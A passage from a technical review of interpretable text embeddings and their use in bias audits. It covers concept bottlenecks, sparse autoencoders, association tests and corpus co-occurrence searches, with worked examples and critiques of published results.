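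CQG-MBQA's predicted answers matched GPT-4o mini's 96% of the time on texts held back from training, but a program that always answered no would have matched 88% of the time, because GPT-4o mini answered yes to only about 12% of the questions. When CQG-MBQA predicted yes, GPT-4o mini had answered no about a quarter of the time. The test also measured only agreement with GPT-4o mini, a language model that makes mistakes of its own.

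Oda and colleagues got the best performance when they counted probabilities above about 0.3 as a yes, so the vector can contain a 1 even where the system gives a no twice the probability of a yes. They warn that if the cutoff is too low, people may disagree with more of the answers. The cutoff that works best for search may therefore work poorly for an audit.

Suppose such a system answers yes to "Does the patient live alone?" for a discharge note. This means that the note's embedding resembles the embeddings of texts for which GPT-4o mini answered yes. The note itself may not mention the patient's home. Similarly, if the embedding model associates a racial group with drug use, that association can produce a yes to a question about drugs. The vector of answers can therefore inherit the embedding model's bias, even though every entry has a sensible name.

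Some answers in the published examples are doubtful. CQG-MBQA answered yes to "Is the research aimed at understanding or treating neurological conditions?" for a trial of cocoa and cognitive function in elderly people. Sun, Huang and colleagues present this as a success because the trial concerns cognition. But a study of cognition in older people need not be about a neurological condition, and a doctor might well have answered no.

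The clusters used to generate the questions come from the same embedding model. If that model places two kinds of note close together, the method may never produce a question that distinguishes them. An auditor can add the missing question by hand, but only after noticing that it's missing.

### Concept bottlenecks for text

The vectors described so far are general-purpose, so a user can feed them into any model. A concept bottleneck is built for one prediction, which it computes only from concept scores. Researchers first used the design for images, with concepts that experts wrote and labeled by hand. *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) automated it for text with Text Bottleneck Models, which build their list of concepts from their own prediction errors.

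Suppose the task is to predict the star rating of a restaurant review, and the list so far contains only food quality and atmosphere. One reviewer praises both but complains about the limited menu, and gives three stars. Another praises everything and gives five. Both reviews have the same concept scores, so the model predicts the same rating for both. The program shows GPT-4 such cases and asks for a new concept, which might be "menu variety". The program refits the model with the new concept and keeps it only if the predictions improve. It repeats this 30 times, so the list never has more than 30 entries.

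GPT-4 also scores the texts. For each concept, it receives a question, a description and a guide to the possible answers, and it must quote the passage that supports its answer. A positive answer counts as +1 and a negative one as −1. "Uncertain" and "not applicable" both count as 0, so a review with mixed comments about the menu gets the same score as one that doesn't mention the menu. The quotations are especially useful in an audit because a reader can check a score against the passage in seconds.

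On three tests of whether a text was positive or negative, the models averaged 89.6% accuracy, close to the 90.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. On detecting fake news, they reached 75.5%, compared with 95.0% for GPT-3.5. Ludan and colleagues suggest that such tasks don't divide neatly into separate concepts. For example, whether a claim is true can depend on when someone made it, and a sum of independent scores can't represent that.

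Poor scoring probably contributed as well. GPT-4 agreed with human workers 89% of the time on a typical restaurant concept, but only 55% of the time on a typical fake-news concept. Even a clearly named concept can depend on information that the text doesn't contain. For instance, GPT-4 rated whether an article would survive fact-checking, although it had no outside sources to check against.

Three of the researchers also reviewed the concepts for six of the tasks. On average, 25% repeated another concept and 15% restated the task, as a concept called "likely to be readmitted" would in a model that predicts readmission. Only 1% were irrelevant. A concept that restates the task looks like an explanation but leaves the whole judgement unexplained inside the scorer.

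Text Bottleneck Models are also expensive, and Ludan and colleagues trained and tested most of them on just 250 texts each. *ClinStructor* (2025) attributes the expense to repeated rounds of training. Its system for turning clinical notes into structured data instead extracts all the features in a single step.

CB-LLM scores texts by comparing embeddings instead of asking a language model to score them. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT list concepts for each possible answer, such as "overpriced" for negative reviews. To score a review on "overpriced", they compared the review's embedding with that of the concept's name. They then trained a layer of the network to reproduce these scores, and fitted a linear model with few non-zero weights on top. The method handled 560,000 training texts, and its accuracy on four standard tasks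 was within a percentage point of an ordinary fine-tuned model's.

Part of that accuracy comes from a questionable step. Before training the layer, the researchers used the true answers to correct the scores, setting a concept's score to zero whenever the concept belonged to a different answer than the text did. Every positive review therefore got a zero for "overpriced", even if the reviewer loved the food and complained about the bill. This raised accuracy by about 3.5 points on average, but it also made the layer learn something closer to "negative review that mentions high prices".

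This correction would be dangerous where the labels are biased. If ChatGPT had listed "weak essay" as a concept for rejected applicants, every accepted applicant would get a zero for it, even those who wrote weak essays. If past reviewers had favoured men, the essay scores, and not only the weights, would then reflect that bias.

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues also showed how a bottleneck lets people remove a concept they consider unfair. When they ablated the concept "overpriced", the predictions for 2,726 reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 2,162 of these reviews, or 79%, as complaining about prices. The other 564 predictions changed even though that model detected no clear complaint about prices, so the concept may have captured something besides price.

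### Anchor texts instead of questions

*LDIR* (Wang, Shen and Huang, 2025) uses 200 to 500 fixed examples, called anchor texts, instead of questions. Each number in an LDIR vector is the similarity between the text and one anchor, measured as the cosine of the angle between their black-box embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. To get a varied set of anchors, the method repeatedly adds the text whose embedding is farthest from those already chosen.

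LDIR scored 82.8 on sentence similarity with 500 anchors, while the original CQG-MBQA scored 77.6 with 9,614 questions. LDIR performs better partly because its similarities to the anchors can take any value, while CQG-MBQA's answers can only be 0 or 1.

The numbers are harder to interpret, though, and Wang and colleagues rate their own method's interpretability as only medium. In their example, the title of a paper on recognising names in text scores 0.76 against an anchor on a related subject, which makes sense, and 0.36 against one about antennas. But if the discharge notes of two racial groups differed in their similarity to some anchor note, the cause could be the illness, the writing style or the length, and an auditor couldn't tell which from the score. An anchor has readable text but doesn't name a concept, so LDIR is better suited to finding notes to examine more closely than to explaining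 why the groups differ.

### Who writes the list

*Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) points out that most concept-based methods for text still depend on an explicit list of concepts. This list limits what an audit can find. Experts can write it, as they did for CHiLL, an earlier system that answered yes/no questions about patient records. The 396 admissions features that Isley and colleagues used also reflect what staff considered important. An expert list is easier to defend because each item has a professional reason to be there and the experts can settle the list before anyone sees the results. It also stays the same between audits, so an auditor can compare this year's gap with last year's.

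Questions written by experts can miss what a biased model relies on, because experts list what ought to matter. Doctors asked what predicts readmission would probably not think of the word "refused", which Soetan found to be twice as common in notes on Black patients. Expert time is also expensive, and questions written for discharge notes are little help with admissions essays.

A language model can write hundreds of questions for a few dollars and may include some that no expert would think of. For a task about whether one sentence follows from another, Ludan and colleagues' program generated a concept called "Hypothesis Truthfulness", which concerns only one of the two sentences. This exposed a known flaw in the dataset, which often lets a model guess the answer without comparing the sentences. In *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Bhan, Choho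 and colleagues use a small language model to add important concepts until the set is complete, with no labels from people or large models.

But these methods select concepts mainly because they help predict the outcome. If the outcome is a biased human judgement, they will favour concepts that reproduce the bias, which can be useful for exposing it but harmful for building a fair system. They can also drop a concept that differs greatly between groups but has no effect on the score. An auditor of chart summaries would still want to know about that concept, because an unflattering description is a harm even when no score depends on it.

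Some researchers mix the two approaches. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) combines human-labeled concepts with concepts from ChatGPT. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025), on hate speech, instead limits its list to single adjectives, which are easy for a person to check.

For a bias audit, it makes sense to test the main claim with a list of questions that experts fixed in advance, and to use a model's suggestions to look for what the experts missed. The auditor should then test any suspicious new concept on documents that weren't used to choose it, because with thousands of questions, the answers to some will differ between two groups by chance.

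### Splitting a group gap by concept

Once a linear model computes a score from named concepts, an auditor can divide the gap between two groups into one part per concept. The model's score for a text is a constant plus the sum of each concept score times its weight. The constant is the same for everyone, so it disappears when we subtract one group's average from the other's:

gap = Σⱼ wⱼ × (mean of concept j in group A − mean of concept j in group B)

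In this invented example, a model uses three yes/no concepts to score patients' risk of returning to hospital. A mean of 0.30 indicates that 30% of the group's notes got a yes.

| Concept in the note | Weight | Mean, group A | Mean, group B | Difference | Contribution to gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed appointments | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Drug use | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
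| Help at home | −0.3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Total | | | | | 0.21 |

Group A's average score is 0.21 higher. Missed appointments have the largest weight, but drug use contributes more to the gap because the groups differ more on it. Help at home lowers the risk, and group A has less of it, so this difference also widens the gap.

The division is exact for the linear model. The drug use question accounts for nearly half of this gap, so the auditor might start by reading the notes for which the answer was yes. If the hospital set that question's weight to zero and kept the other weights the same, the gap would fall to 0.11. If it refitted the model without the question, the gap might shrink less, because the model could put more weight on missed appointments.

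The arithmetic doesn't show whether the concept scores are right. Suppose a careful reader finds drug use in only 25% of group A's notes and agrees with the scorer about group B. The real difference is then 0.05, which contributes 0.025 to the gap. The other 0.075, more than a third of the whole gap, comes from the scorer's mistakes. The arithmetic also doesn't show whether the weights are fair or carry label bias.

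Overlapping concepts can make individual contributions meaningless. Suppose the list also has a question about "substance misuse" that gets the same answers as "drug use". The regression could give one a weight of 2.0 and the other −1.5 without changing the predictions. The contributions would be 0.40 and −0.30, which look alarming but add up to the old 0.10. Ridge regression makes such extreme weights unlikely, but it still divides the contribution between similar concepts. When a quarter of the concepts are redundant, as in Ludan and colleagues' review, an auditor should add up the contributions of related concepts before interpreting any of them.

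Many medical models predict a probability with logistic regression. The formula then applies to the log-odds, the scale on which the model adds up its weights, not to the probability. An increase of 0.21 in the log-odds raises a 50% risk to about 55%, but a 5% risk only to about 6%.

If the linear model approximates a black-box system, the concepts may not explain all of the system's gap between the groups. If the system's scores differed by 0.30, the three concepts would account for 0.21, and the remaining 0.09 would come from something outside the list or from a relationship that a weighted sum can't capture. A large remainder is a reason to extend the list before drawing conclusions.

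The gap in the table is between different patients, but the same calculation works for a correspondence experiment. The auditor replaces the difference in group means with the average change in each concept score between the two versions of a note. If changing only the name raises the share of notes that get a yes for drug use by 0.04, that concept adds 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 to the bias. The patients' health is the same in both versions, so the scorer must have responded to the name.

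## Reading concepts from a model's internal activations

A list of written questions can only find concepts that someone thought to ask about. The answers also describe the document itself, which may differ from how the audited model represents it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on the language model's internal activations. It learns a set of concepts without a list of questions, and researchers name the concepts afterwards.

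### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. After each layer, every token has a vector of activations, which contains 2,304 numbers in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Each number tends to respond to several unrelated things, so the numbers are hard to interpret individually. A common explanation is that the network represents more concepts than the vector has numbers by using a different direction for each concept, where a direction is a particular combination of all the numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to recover those directions.

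Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard equations. An encoder turns the activation vector x into a much longer vector z, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from z:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Each entry of z is a latent, and each column of W_dec is one latent's direction. The function f typically sets negative values to zero. The first term of the last formula is the reconstruction error. The second is λ times the sum of the latents' values, which pushes most latents to zero. Some SAEs drop this penalty and keep only the k largest latents for each token.

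In an invented example, activations have only two numbers, and an SAE has three latents: "hospital" with direction (1, 0), "drug use" with (0, 1) and "prison" with (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activation (1.2, 1.6) exactly either by setting "prison" to 2 and the others to zero, or by setting "hospital" to 1.2, "drug use" to 1.6 and "prison" to zero. The penalty is 2λ the first way and 2.8λ the second, so training favours "prison". But an SAE that never learned a prison latent would describe the same token as a mix of hospital and drug use, with zero reconstruction error.

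### One vector per document

An SAE produces a vector for every token, but an audit usually needs one for every document. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) keep each latent's highest value in the document. If a drug-use latent is 3.1 on the word "heroin" in a discharge note and zero everywhere else, the note's value for that latent is 3.1. For some analyses, they then reduce each value to yes or no.

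With this rule, one passing mention can count as much as a whole page. "Denies heroin use" may get the same value as "uses heroin". A longer note also has more chances to activate any latent, so if doctors write longer notes about one group of patients, that group's notes will seem to contain more of almost every concept. An auditor can check for this by comparing notes of similar length.

To label a latent, Jiang, Sun and colleagues show a language model ten random phrases that activate it and ten that don't, and ask it to describe what the activating phrases share. But they mostly reused existing labels. Their SAE came from Goodfire, an interpretability company, which trained it on layer 50 of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B using chatbot conversations. Labels that fit chat may not fit hospital notes, so a clinical audit may have to relabel the latents using clinical text.

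The researchers use these vectors to compare two collections of documents. For each latent, they subtract the share of documents that activate it in one collection from the share in the other, and look at the largest differences. They tested this on film descriptions from different genres and on answers written in different tones. GPT-5 compared the top five latents with the true difference and gave 1 point for a match, 0.5 for a related concept and 0 for an unrelated one. The average score was 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones.

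An auditor could use the same method to compare the notes written about two groups of patients, or to look for concepts that tend to occur together in a training corpus. In this study, asking a language model to propose the differences between collections cost two to eight times as much as this method. When the researchers compared chatbots' answers, they relabeled the top 200 latents instead of trusting the existing labels, and had a language model check every proposed difference against the answers.

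### The audited model or a reader model

Jiang, Sun and colleagues call Llama their "reader model". It reads texts that other models or people wrote, and its SAE describes those texts. They used it to compare answers from Grok-4 and nine other chatbots without looking inside any of them. If a hospital's risk model runs on a different network, latents from Llama can show that one group's notes mention drug use more often, but not that the risk model uses this information.

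A reader model scores text, so its inherited bias can affect the results. If Gemma 2 is the reader, for example, the latent that Ahsan and Wallace found could mark a note as drug-related because the note mentions the patient's race.

An SAE trained on the audited model can support stronger claims, because an auditor can intervene on a latent while the model runs, as Ahsan and Wallace did. This requires access to the model's activations, which developers of commercial models rarely give outsiders.

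Even if editing a concept's direction changes a model's output, the model may not normally use that concept to produce the output. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a counterexample from earlier work in which a direction inside a network combines two parts. One part follows the concept but has no connection to the output, while the other affects the output but is normally inactive. Editing along the combined direction changes the answer through a route that the model wasn't using before. Conversely, if a model carries the same information along two routes, ablating a latent on one of them may change nothing, even though the model normally uses that latent.

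### Latents without descriptions

Jiang, Sun and colleagues found descriptions for only 61,521 of the 65,536 latents in Goodfire's SAE. They suggest that the other 4,015, about 6%, may lack descriptions because Goodfire removed what it called "a significant portion of harmful features".

Removing such features makes sense for a company that doesn't want customers to steer a model toward abuse, but it is a serious problem for a bias audit, because slurs, hostile stereotypes and sexual or violent content are the concepts a provider is most likely to consider harmful. An auditor who compares notes written about two groups using only the described latents might find no difference in degrading language because the relevant latents are missing.

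The audit should therefore report how many latents lack descriptions. If the provider still supplies values for these latents, the auditor can check whether any differ between groups and read the passages that activate the ones that do. If the provider has withheld the values too, the auditor needs another SAE or a list of written questions for this kind of content.

### A bias score from concept vectors

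*Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses an SAE to measure bias without test cases about people. Its method, BiasLens, compares how close a model's internal representation of a concept such as "surgery" is to its representations of two groups.

For each concept, GPT-4o writes 150 short sentences about it, and the researchers add 150 unrelated sentences from the web. At every layer of the audited model, they train a simple classifier on the activations of each sentence's last token to tell the two sets apart. Each classifier's weights give a direction in that layer's activation space that points toward the concept.

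They then run the model twice on a prompt such as "I am diagnosing a patient as a doctor. The patient is". The first run is normal. In the second, they push the activations along the concept's direction at every layer until the classifier is 99.9% sure that the concept is present. An SAE encodes the final activations from both runs, and the difference between the two encodings, after scaling, is the concept's vector C. The bias score compares a target concept with two reference concepts:

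S = |cos(C_target, C_ref1) − cos(C_target, C_ref2)|

The cosine again measures how similar two vectors are. If "surgery" had a cosine of 0.60 with "private insurance" and 0.49 with "public insurance", the score would be the difference, 0.11.

In Gemma 2 2B, the score for surgery and type of insurance was 0.113, and the score for pain and gender was 0.117. The scores for race were much lower, from 0.001 for pain to 0.032 for mental illness. Because the formula takes an absolute value, a score doesn't show which group is closer to the concept. Without a comparison with pairs of concepts that should show no bias, it is also hard to say whether 0.11 is large. Gao, Wan and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single prompt could make the results vary.

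The reported agreement with established bias measures is strong, with rank correlations above 0.85. A correlation of 1 means two measures put the concepts in the same order, and −1 means the orders are opposite.

| Compared with | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in classification performance (F1) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 0.14 | 0.89 | −0.94 |
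| Individual fairness | 0.43 | 0.77 | −0.71 |
| Group fairness | 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Association test for sentences | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Probabilities of gendered sentences | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

Only four of the 18 correlations are above 0.85, all in the top four rows. Those rows cover six concepts from restaurant and film reviews, such as food, service and acting, and their "groups" were positive and negative sentiment. With six items, swapping two neighbours in an otherwise identical ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.94, so these figures can change a lot by chance. Only the bottom two rows concern a social group. They test gender and occupation, and show moderate to weak agreement.

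The paper also suggests that a patient's insurance status can lead a model to make biased diagnoses, but its medical test did not measure diagnoses. At best, the score shows that a model represents an association. A low score doesn't show that a model is unbiased, either. Gemma 2 2B scored close to zero on race for five medical concepts, yet when a small Gemma 2 model generated fictional patients with cocaine use in Ahsan and Wallace's study, most of them were Black.

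### Putting learned concepts on the prediction path

A sparse autoencoder extracts latents from a model's activations, but the model may not use them in that form. In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor instead build a classifier that must predict from learned concepts.

One method attaches a small module to each layer of a pretrained network. In a test on toxic comments, the module turns each token's activations into 40 concept values and multiplies each value by a gate between 0 and 1, so that a concept can count for one token and not for another. The system then takes a weighted average of the values over the tokens and combines the layers. The final step is linear, as in the readable models of the previous section. The system learns the concepts itself instead of taking them from a person or a list. Extra terms in the training formula favor using few concepts at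 a time and avoiding duplicates.

The drop in performance depended on the task. On toxic comments, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.708, compared with 0.716 for an ordinary version of the same network. On 28 emotions, it fell from 0.523 to 0.459, mostly because of rare emotions.

To test whether the classifier depends on its concepts, the researchers ablated the concepts that contributed most to a prediction and, for comparison, the same number chosen at random. For toxic comments that the system had recognized, targeted ablation lowered the predicted probability by 0.347 on average, compared with 0.003 for random ablation. For emotions, ablating the top ten concepts lowered it by 0.283, compared with 0.001 for ten random concepts.

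Much of this large contrast follows from the test's design. Removing the largest contributions to a sum lowers the sum, while random ablation mostly removes concepts that are already inactive, since only about 22 were noticeably active in the toxicity model. A control system for emotions, trained without any of the terms that encourage distinct concepts, had an even larger gap between targeted and random ablation (0.368 against 0.282). The test therefore confirms that the classifier uses these numbers, but gives little evidence about whether a person can understand them. A harder test would compare the top concepts with others that are just as active.

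The concepts' names can also be wrong. Two language models proposed a name for each concept from the phrases that activated it, and a third picked one. When automated checks compared the names with the evidence, 65% met a strict standard overall, and 62% did for toxicity. One toxicity concept was named "Possessive Noun Phrase / Anti-Muslim sentiment". An auditor who trusted that name would have reported a religious bias without evidence, because the text that activated the concept was mostly crude language about sex and body parts.

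#### Reducing sensitivity to identity

Toxicity classifiers often give a harmless comment a high score just because it mentions a group, such as gay people or Muslims. To reduce this, Ranjbar and colleagues froze the whole system and learned only a multiplier for each concept's weight and a small correction to each label's constant. They trained these to stay close to the original predictions, raise fewer false alarms about comments that mention a group, and change the score less when one identity term replaces another.

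| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in log-odds when the identity term changes | 0.448 | 0.236 | Better |
| Ranking toxic comments that mention no group above harmless ones that do (AUC) | 0.905 | 0.934 | Better |
| Ranking toxic comments that mention a group above harmless ones that don't (AUC) | 0.970 | 0.951 | Worse |
| Largest accuracy gap for a group | 0.183 | 0.160 | Better |
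| F1 for toxicity | 0.708 | 0.698 | Worse |
| Calibration error | 0.279 | 0.315 | Worse |
| Brier score (squared error of the probabilities) | 0.152 | 0.150 | Slightly better |

A change of 0.448 in the log-odds can move a 50% probability to about 61%. After the adjustment, the average change would move it to about 56%. The adjustment substantially reduces the effect of the identity term but does not eliminate it.

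The second and third rows probably have the same cause. If the adjustment lowers the scores of comments that mention a group, harmless comments about the group cause fewer false alarms, but attacks on it become harder to catch. Someone has to decide whether that is a good trade for the people concerned. Calibration error measures how far predicted probabilities are from actual frequencies. It increased, so a moderator should trust the percentages less than before.

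This result did not depend on the names. The researchers didn't select identity concepts by hand, and the same procedure could presumably adjust a vector with no names. An auditor who wants to know what the adjustment suppressed still has to work out what the concepts with reduced weights represent.

### How reliable are SAE latents?

An auditor who can already name a concept can train a probe, a simple classifier that learns from labeled examples to detect the concept in a model's activations. This takes less compute than training an SAE. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes built on SAE latents with ordinary ones on 113 yes/no tasks. They also tried small samples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test texts that differed from the training texts, all conditions where one might expect a readable representation to help. Adding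 SAE probes to a set of five ordinary methods brought no consistent gain.

They also showed that a weak comparison can make an SAE look better than it is. When the SAE probes used every token in a text and the ordinary probes used only the last one, the SAE probes did better on 19.6% of tasks. That share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could use every token too. An auditor who wants to find out whether a risk model's activations reveal a patient's race should therefore start with an ordinary probe.

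Some latents were also narrower than their descriptions, and others had the wrong description. A latent for "living room" detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but didn't respond to the French translation. Another was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors" but identified Italian places and things, with an AUC of 0.989. In a hospital audit, a latent labeled "drug use" could similarly miss notes that use different slang.

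#### Training the same SAE twice

SAEs trained from different random starting values can learn different latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting values. They counted a latent as reappearing if another SAE had one with a similar direction (a cosine of at least 0.7). On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, but a smaller group almost never did.

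Other estimates vary widely. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% of latents are shared between runs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the figure depends heavily on k, which sets how sparse the SAE is. With a billion tokens of training, about 64% of latents were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128, and almost none at k = 256. An auditor therefore can't assume that a published SAE is stable just because another one is.

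Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents mostly respond to surface features such as capital letters or parts of words, and that removing them barely affects the model's predictions. But together these latents cover much the same region of the activation space in every run. The SAEs seem to divide that region differently each time, much as the SAE in the invented example could represent one activation as "prison" or as a mix of "hospital" and "drug use".

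That is less reassuring for a bias audit than for general research. Unstable latents are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and the concepts that matter in an audit can also be rare. For example, a note may mention the patient's race once. A latent that hardly affects predictions across millions of tokens could still matter a lot in the few notes where it is active.

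#### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE never reconstructs the activations perfectly, and no latent represents the part it misses. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether good reconstruction means the latents are right, using artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions. When some directions occurred much more often than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the directions they recovered were the most common ones.

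The true directions in real language models are unknown, so the researchers compared normal SAEs with restricted versions, in which they fixed part of the network at random values or kept it close to those values. The restricted versions scored about as well as the normal ones: 0.87 versus 0.90 for how well descriptions fit the latents, 0.69 versus 0.72 for detecting known concepts, and 0.73 versus 0.72 for targeted edits. I think this shows a weakness in the tests more than in SAEs, partly because some of the restricted versions could still learn a good deal. Still, a high score on these tests is poor evidence that an SAE has found the concepts a model uses.

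The missing part also complicates interventions. If an auditor ablates a latent and feeds the model the SAE's reconstruction, the output may change because of the ablation or because the reconstruction lost something else. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend changing only the part of the activation that belongs to the edited latents:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Here h is the original activation, D holds the latents' directions, and z and z′ are the latents before and after the edit. The edit keeps the part of h that the SAE failed to reconstruct. In the invented example, lowering "prison" from 2 to 0 subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from h. The auditor should also try edits of the same size along other directions, to test whether the size of the edit, rather than its direction, changes the output.

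### The case for using SAEs anyway

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) accepts much of this criticism, but argues that the negative results concern concepts researchers already had in mind, while the strength of SAEs is finding concepts nobody has named yet. Its examples include unknown concepts that bias a model's outputs and spurious correlations in models that predict health outcomes.

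Some of the critics' own results support this. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, an SAE latent responded to ungrammatical sentences that were labeled as correct, which led the researchers to conclude that many labels were wrong. In another, a latent for punctuation led them to notice that ChatGPT text ended in a full stop more often than human text did. An ordinary classifier could also reveal both problems, but the researchers first found them by looking at the latents. They also say that their study isn't a wholesale case against SAEs.

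Instability also has partial remedies. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After some further training, the new SAE was more stable than a normal one and reconstructed the activations about as well. An auditor with a single SAE can also get some warning of which latents are unstable. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* used statistics from one run to predict latent stability, with an AUC of 0.869.

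The defence works well for positive findings, because an auditor can check them by other means. If a latent suggests that one group's notes contain more language about blame, people can read a fresh sample of notes to check. If the question is whether the audited model uses that language, the auditor can remove it from the notes and compare the scores. A finding of no bias is much harder to defend, because the relevant latent may have no description or may be missing from this training run, or the information may lie in the part of the activations that the SAE didn't reconstruct.

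## Tracing a biased association to the training text

A latent that links a racial group with drug use shows that a model learned the association, but does not identify the text it learned it from. To establish that the association came from the training text, an auditor needs evidence that it is present in both the text and the model, and that changing the text changes the association in the model. Most auditors skip the last step because it usually requires retraining a model.

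Some studies look only at text. *Interrogating Racism in the Medical Literature Using Word Embeddings* (Liao, Darwish and colleagues) analysed 871 medical journal articles that mention racism and found that hedging words such as "maybe" were closer to racism-related words than more confident language was. It didn't test whether any clinical model had learned this pattern. Others look only at models. *Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories* (Sogancioglu, Mijsters and colleagues, 2022) found gender associations in two sets of clinical embeddings, and some of these associations conflicted with the medical literature.

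Even when a text and a model share an association, the text may not be the source. Most language models learn from several collections of text in turn, and the same prejudice can appear in all of them. A clinical model that links Black patients with violence may have learned that link from hospital notes, or from web pages or scientific papers it was trained on earlier.

### Association tests

The best-known test for associations in embeddings is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published in 2017. They modeled it on a psychological test of unconscious bias. The researcher picks two sets of target words, X and Y, such as typical names of young and old people, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. For each target word w, the test computes how much closer it is to A than to B:

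s(w, A, B) = (mean of cos(w, a) over A) − (mean of cos(w, b) over B)

It then compares the two sets of target words:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

A large d means that X is closer to A, relative to B, than Y is, but it doesn't show how either group relates to A or B on its own. *ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024) therefore measures the association at three levels: d as the overall effect, a separate effect for each group, and the average similarities used to calculate both. The table gives three of its results for GloVe, a set of word embeddings trained on web text. Positive effects indicate an association with pleasant words.

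| Groups compared | Overall effect | First group alone | Second group alone | First group's similarity to pleasant / unpleasant words | Second group's similarity to pleasant / unpleasant words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musical instruments and weapons | 1.53 | 1.15 | −0.59 | 0.11 / 0.05 | 0.12 / 0.16 |
| Young and old people's names | 1.21 | 1.09 | 0.94 | 0.20 / 0.11 | 0.07 / 0.02 |
| European American and African American names | 1.28 | 1.12 | 0.63 (not significant) | 0.18 / 0.10 | 0.02 / 0.00 |

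All three overall effects are large, but only the test of instruments and weapons showed one group closer to pleasant words and the other closer to unpleasant words, which is how people tend to interpret such a score. Young and old names were both closer to pleasant words. African American names had almost no similarity to either set of words, and Wolfe and colleagues suggest that the training text contained too few of these names. None of the GloVe tests about social groups showed one group as pleasant and the other as unpleasant.

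Hostile text about a group and a shortage of text about it can produce similar WEAT scores, so an auditor can't tell from the score alone which one caused a bias. Removing hostile documents would not fix a shortage. An auditor with access to the corpus can start by counting how often names associated with the group occur.

The overall effect can also mislead when researchers compare corpora. Wolfe and colleagues tested whether embeddings trained on English books from separate decades associated mathematics more with men and the arts more with women. The overall effect fell to 0.07 around 1960 and rose to 1.25 in the 1990s, as if an old stereotype had returned. But the arts had a significant female association only from the 1810s to the 1930s, and in the 1990s neither subject had a significant association with either gender. Comparing embeddings trained on different texts is a step toward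 showing that the text matters, although books from different decades differ in much more than their treatment of women.

### Searching a corpus for linked concepts

Association tests only find links between words that someone chose to test. Jiang, Sun and colleagues instead search a corpus for pairs of SAE latents that occur in the same documents more often than chance would predict. They measure this with normalised pointwise mutual information:

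NPMI(i, j) = ln[P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j))] / (−ln P(i, j))

P(i) is the share of documents that contain concept i, and P(i, j) is the share that contain both i and concept j. The result is 0 if the concepts are unrelated, 1 if they occur only together, and negative if they occur together less often than they would by chance.

Suppose 5% of discharge notes mention drug use, 4% describe the patient as Black, and 1% do both. If the concepts were unrelated, 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.2% of notes would contain both, so they occur together five times as often as expected. The NPMI is ln 5 / (−ln 0.01) = 1.61 / 4.61, or about 0.35.

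Many pairs with a high NPMI are trivial, such as "dog" and "pet", so the researchers compare embeddings of the latents' descriptions and keep only pairs whose descriptions are dissimilar. In one test they also required an NPMI above 0.6. That cutoff would miss the fivefold link in the example, which would reach 0.6 only if about half of the notes on Black patients mentioned drug use. A bias audit needs a lower cutoff, which produces more false leads. The 61,521 described latents form nearly 1.9 billion pairs, so it makes sense to start with the latents for social groups.

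To test the search, Jiang, Sun and colleagues hid 10 artificial texts among 990 from the Pile, a large open collection of training text. The search recovered the unusual combinations in the artificial texts, such as Croatian with many emojis and baseball rules explained in slang. A language model given the same 1,000 texts found these combinations in some random orderings of the texts but not in others. In a larger test, it detected the combination of Croatian and emojis in at most two of ten batches, even when such texts made up 1% of the corpus.

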